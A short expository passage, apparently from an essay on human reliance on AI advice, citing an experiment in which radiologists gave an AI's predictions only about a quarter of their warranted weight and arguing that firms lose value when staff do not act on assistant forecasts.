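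None of these studies tested whether people stop using an assistant that ignores a relevant fact. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment knew that the AI hadn't seen the clinical history, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. But they gave its predictions only about a quarter of the weight they deserved. A firm could therefore lose much of an assistant's value even if its staff keep asking for forecasts, because they may not act on the answers.
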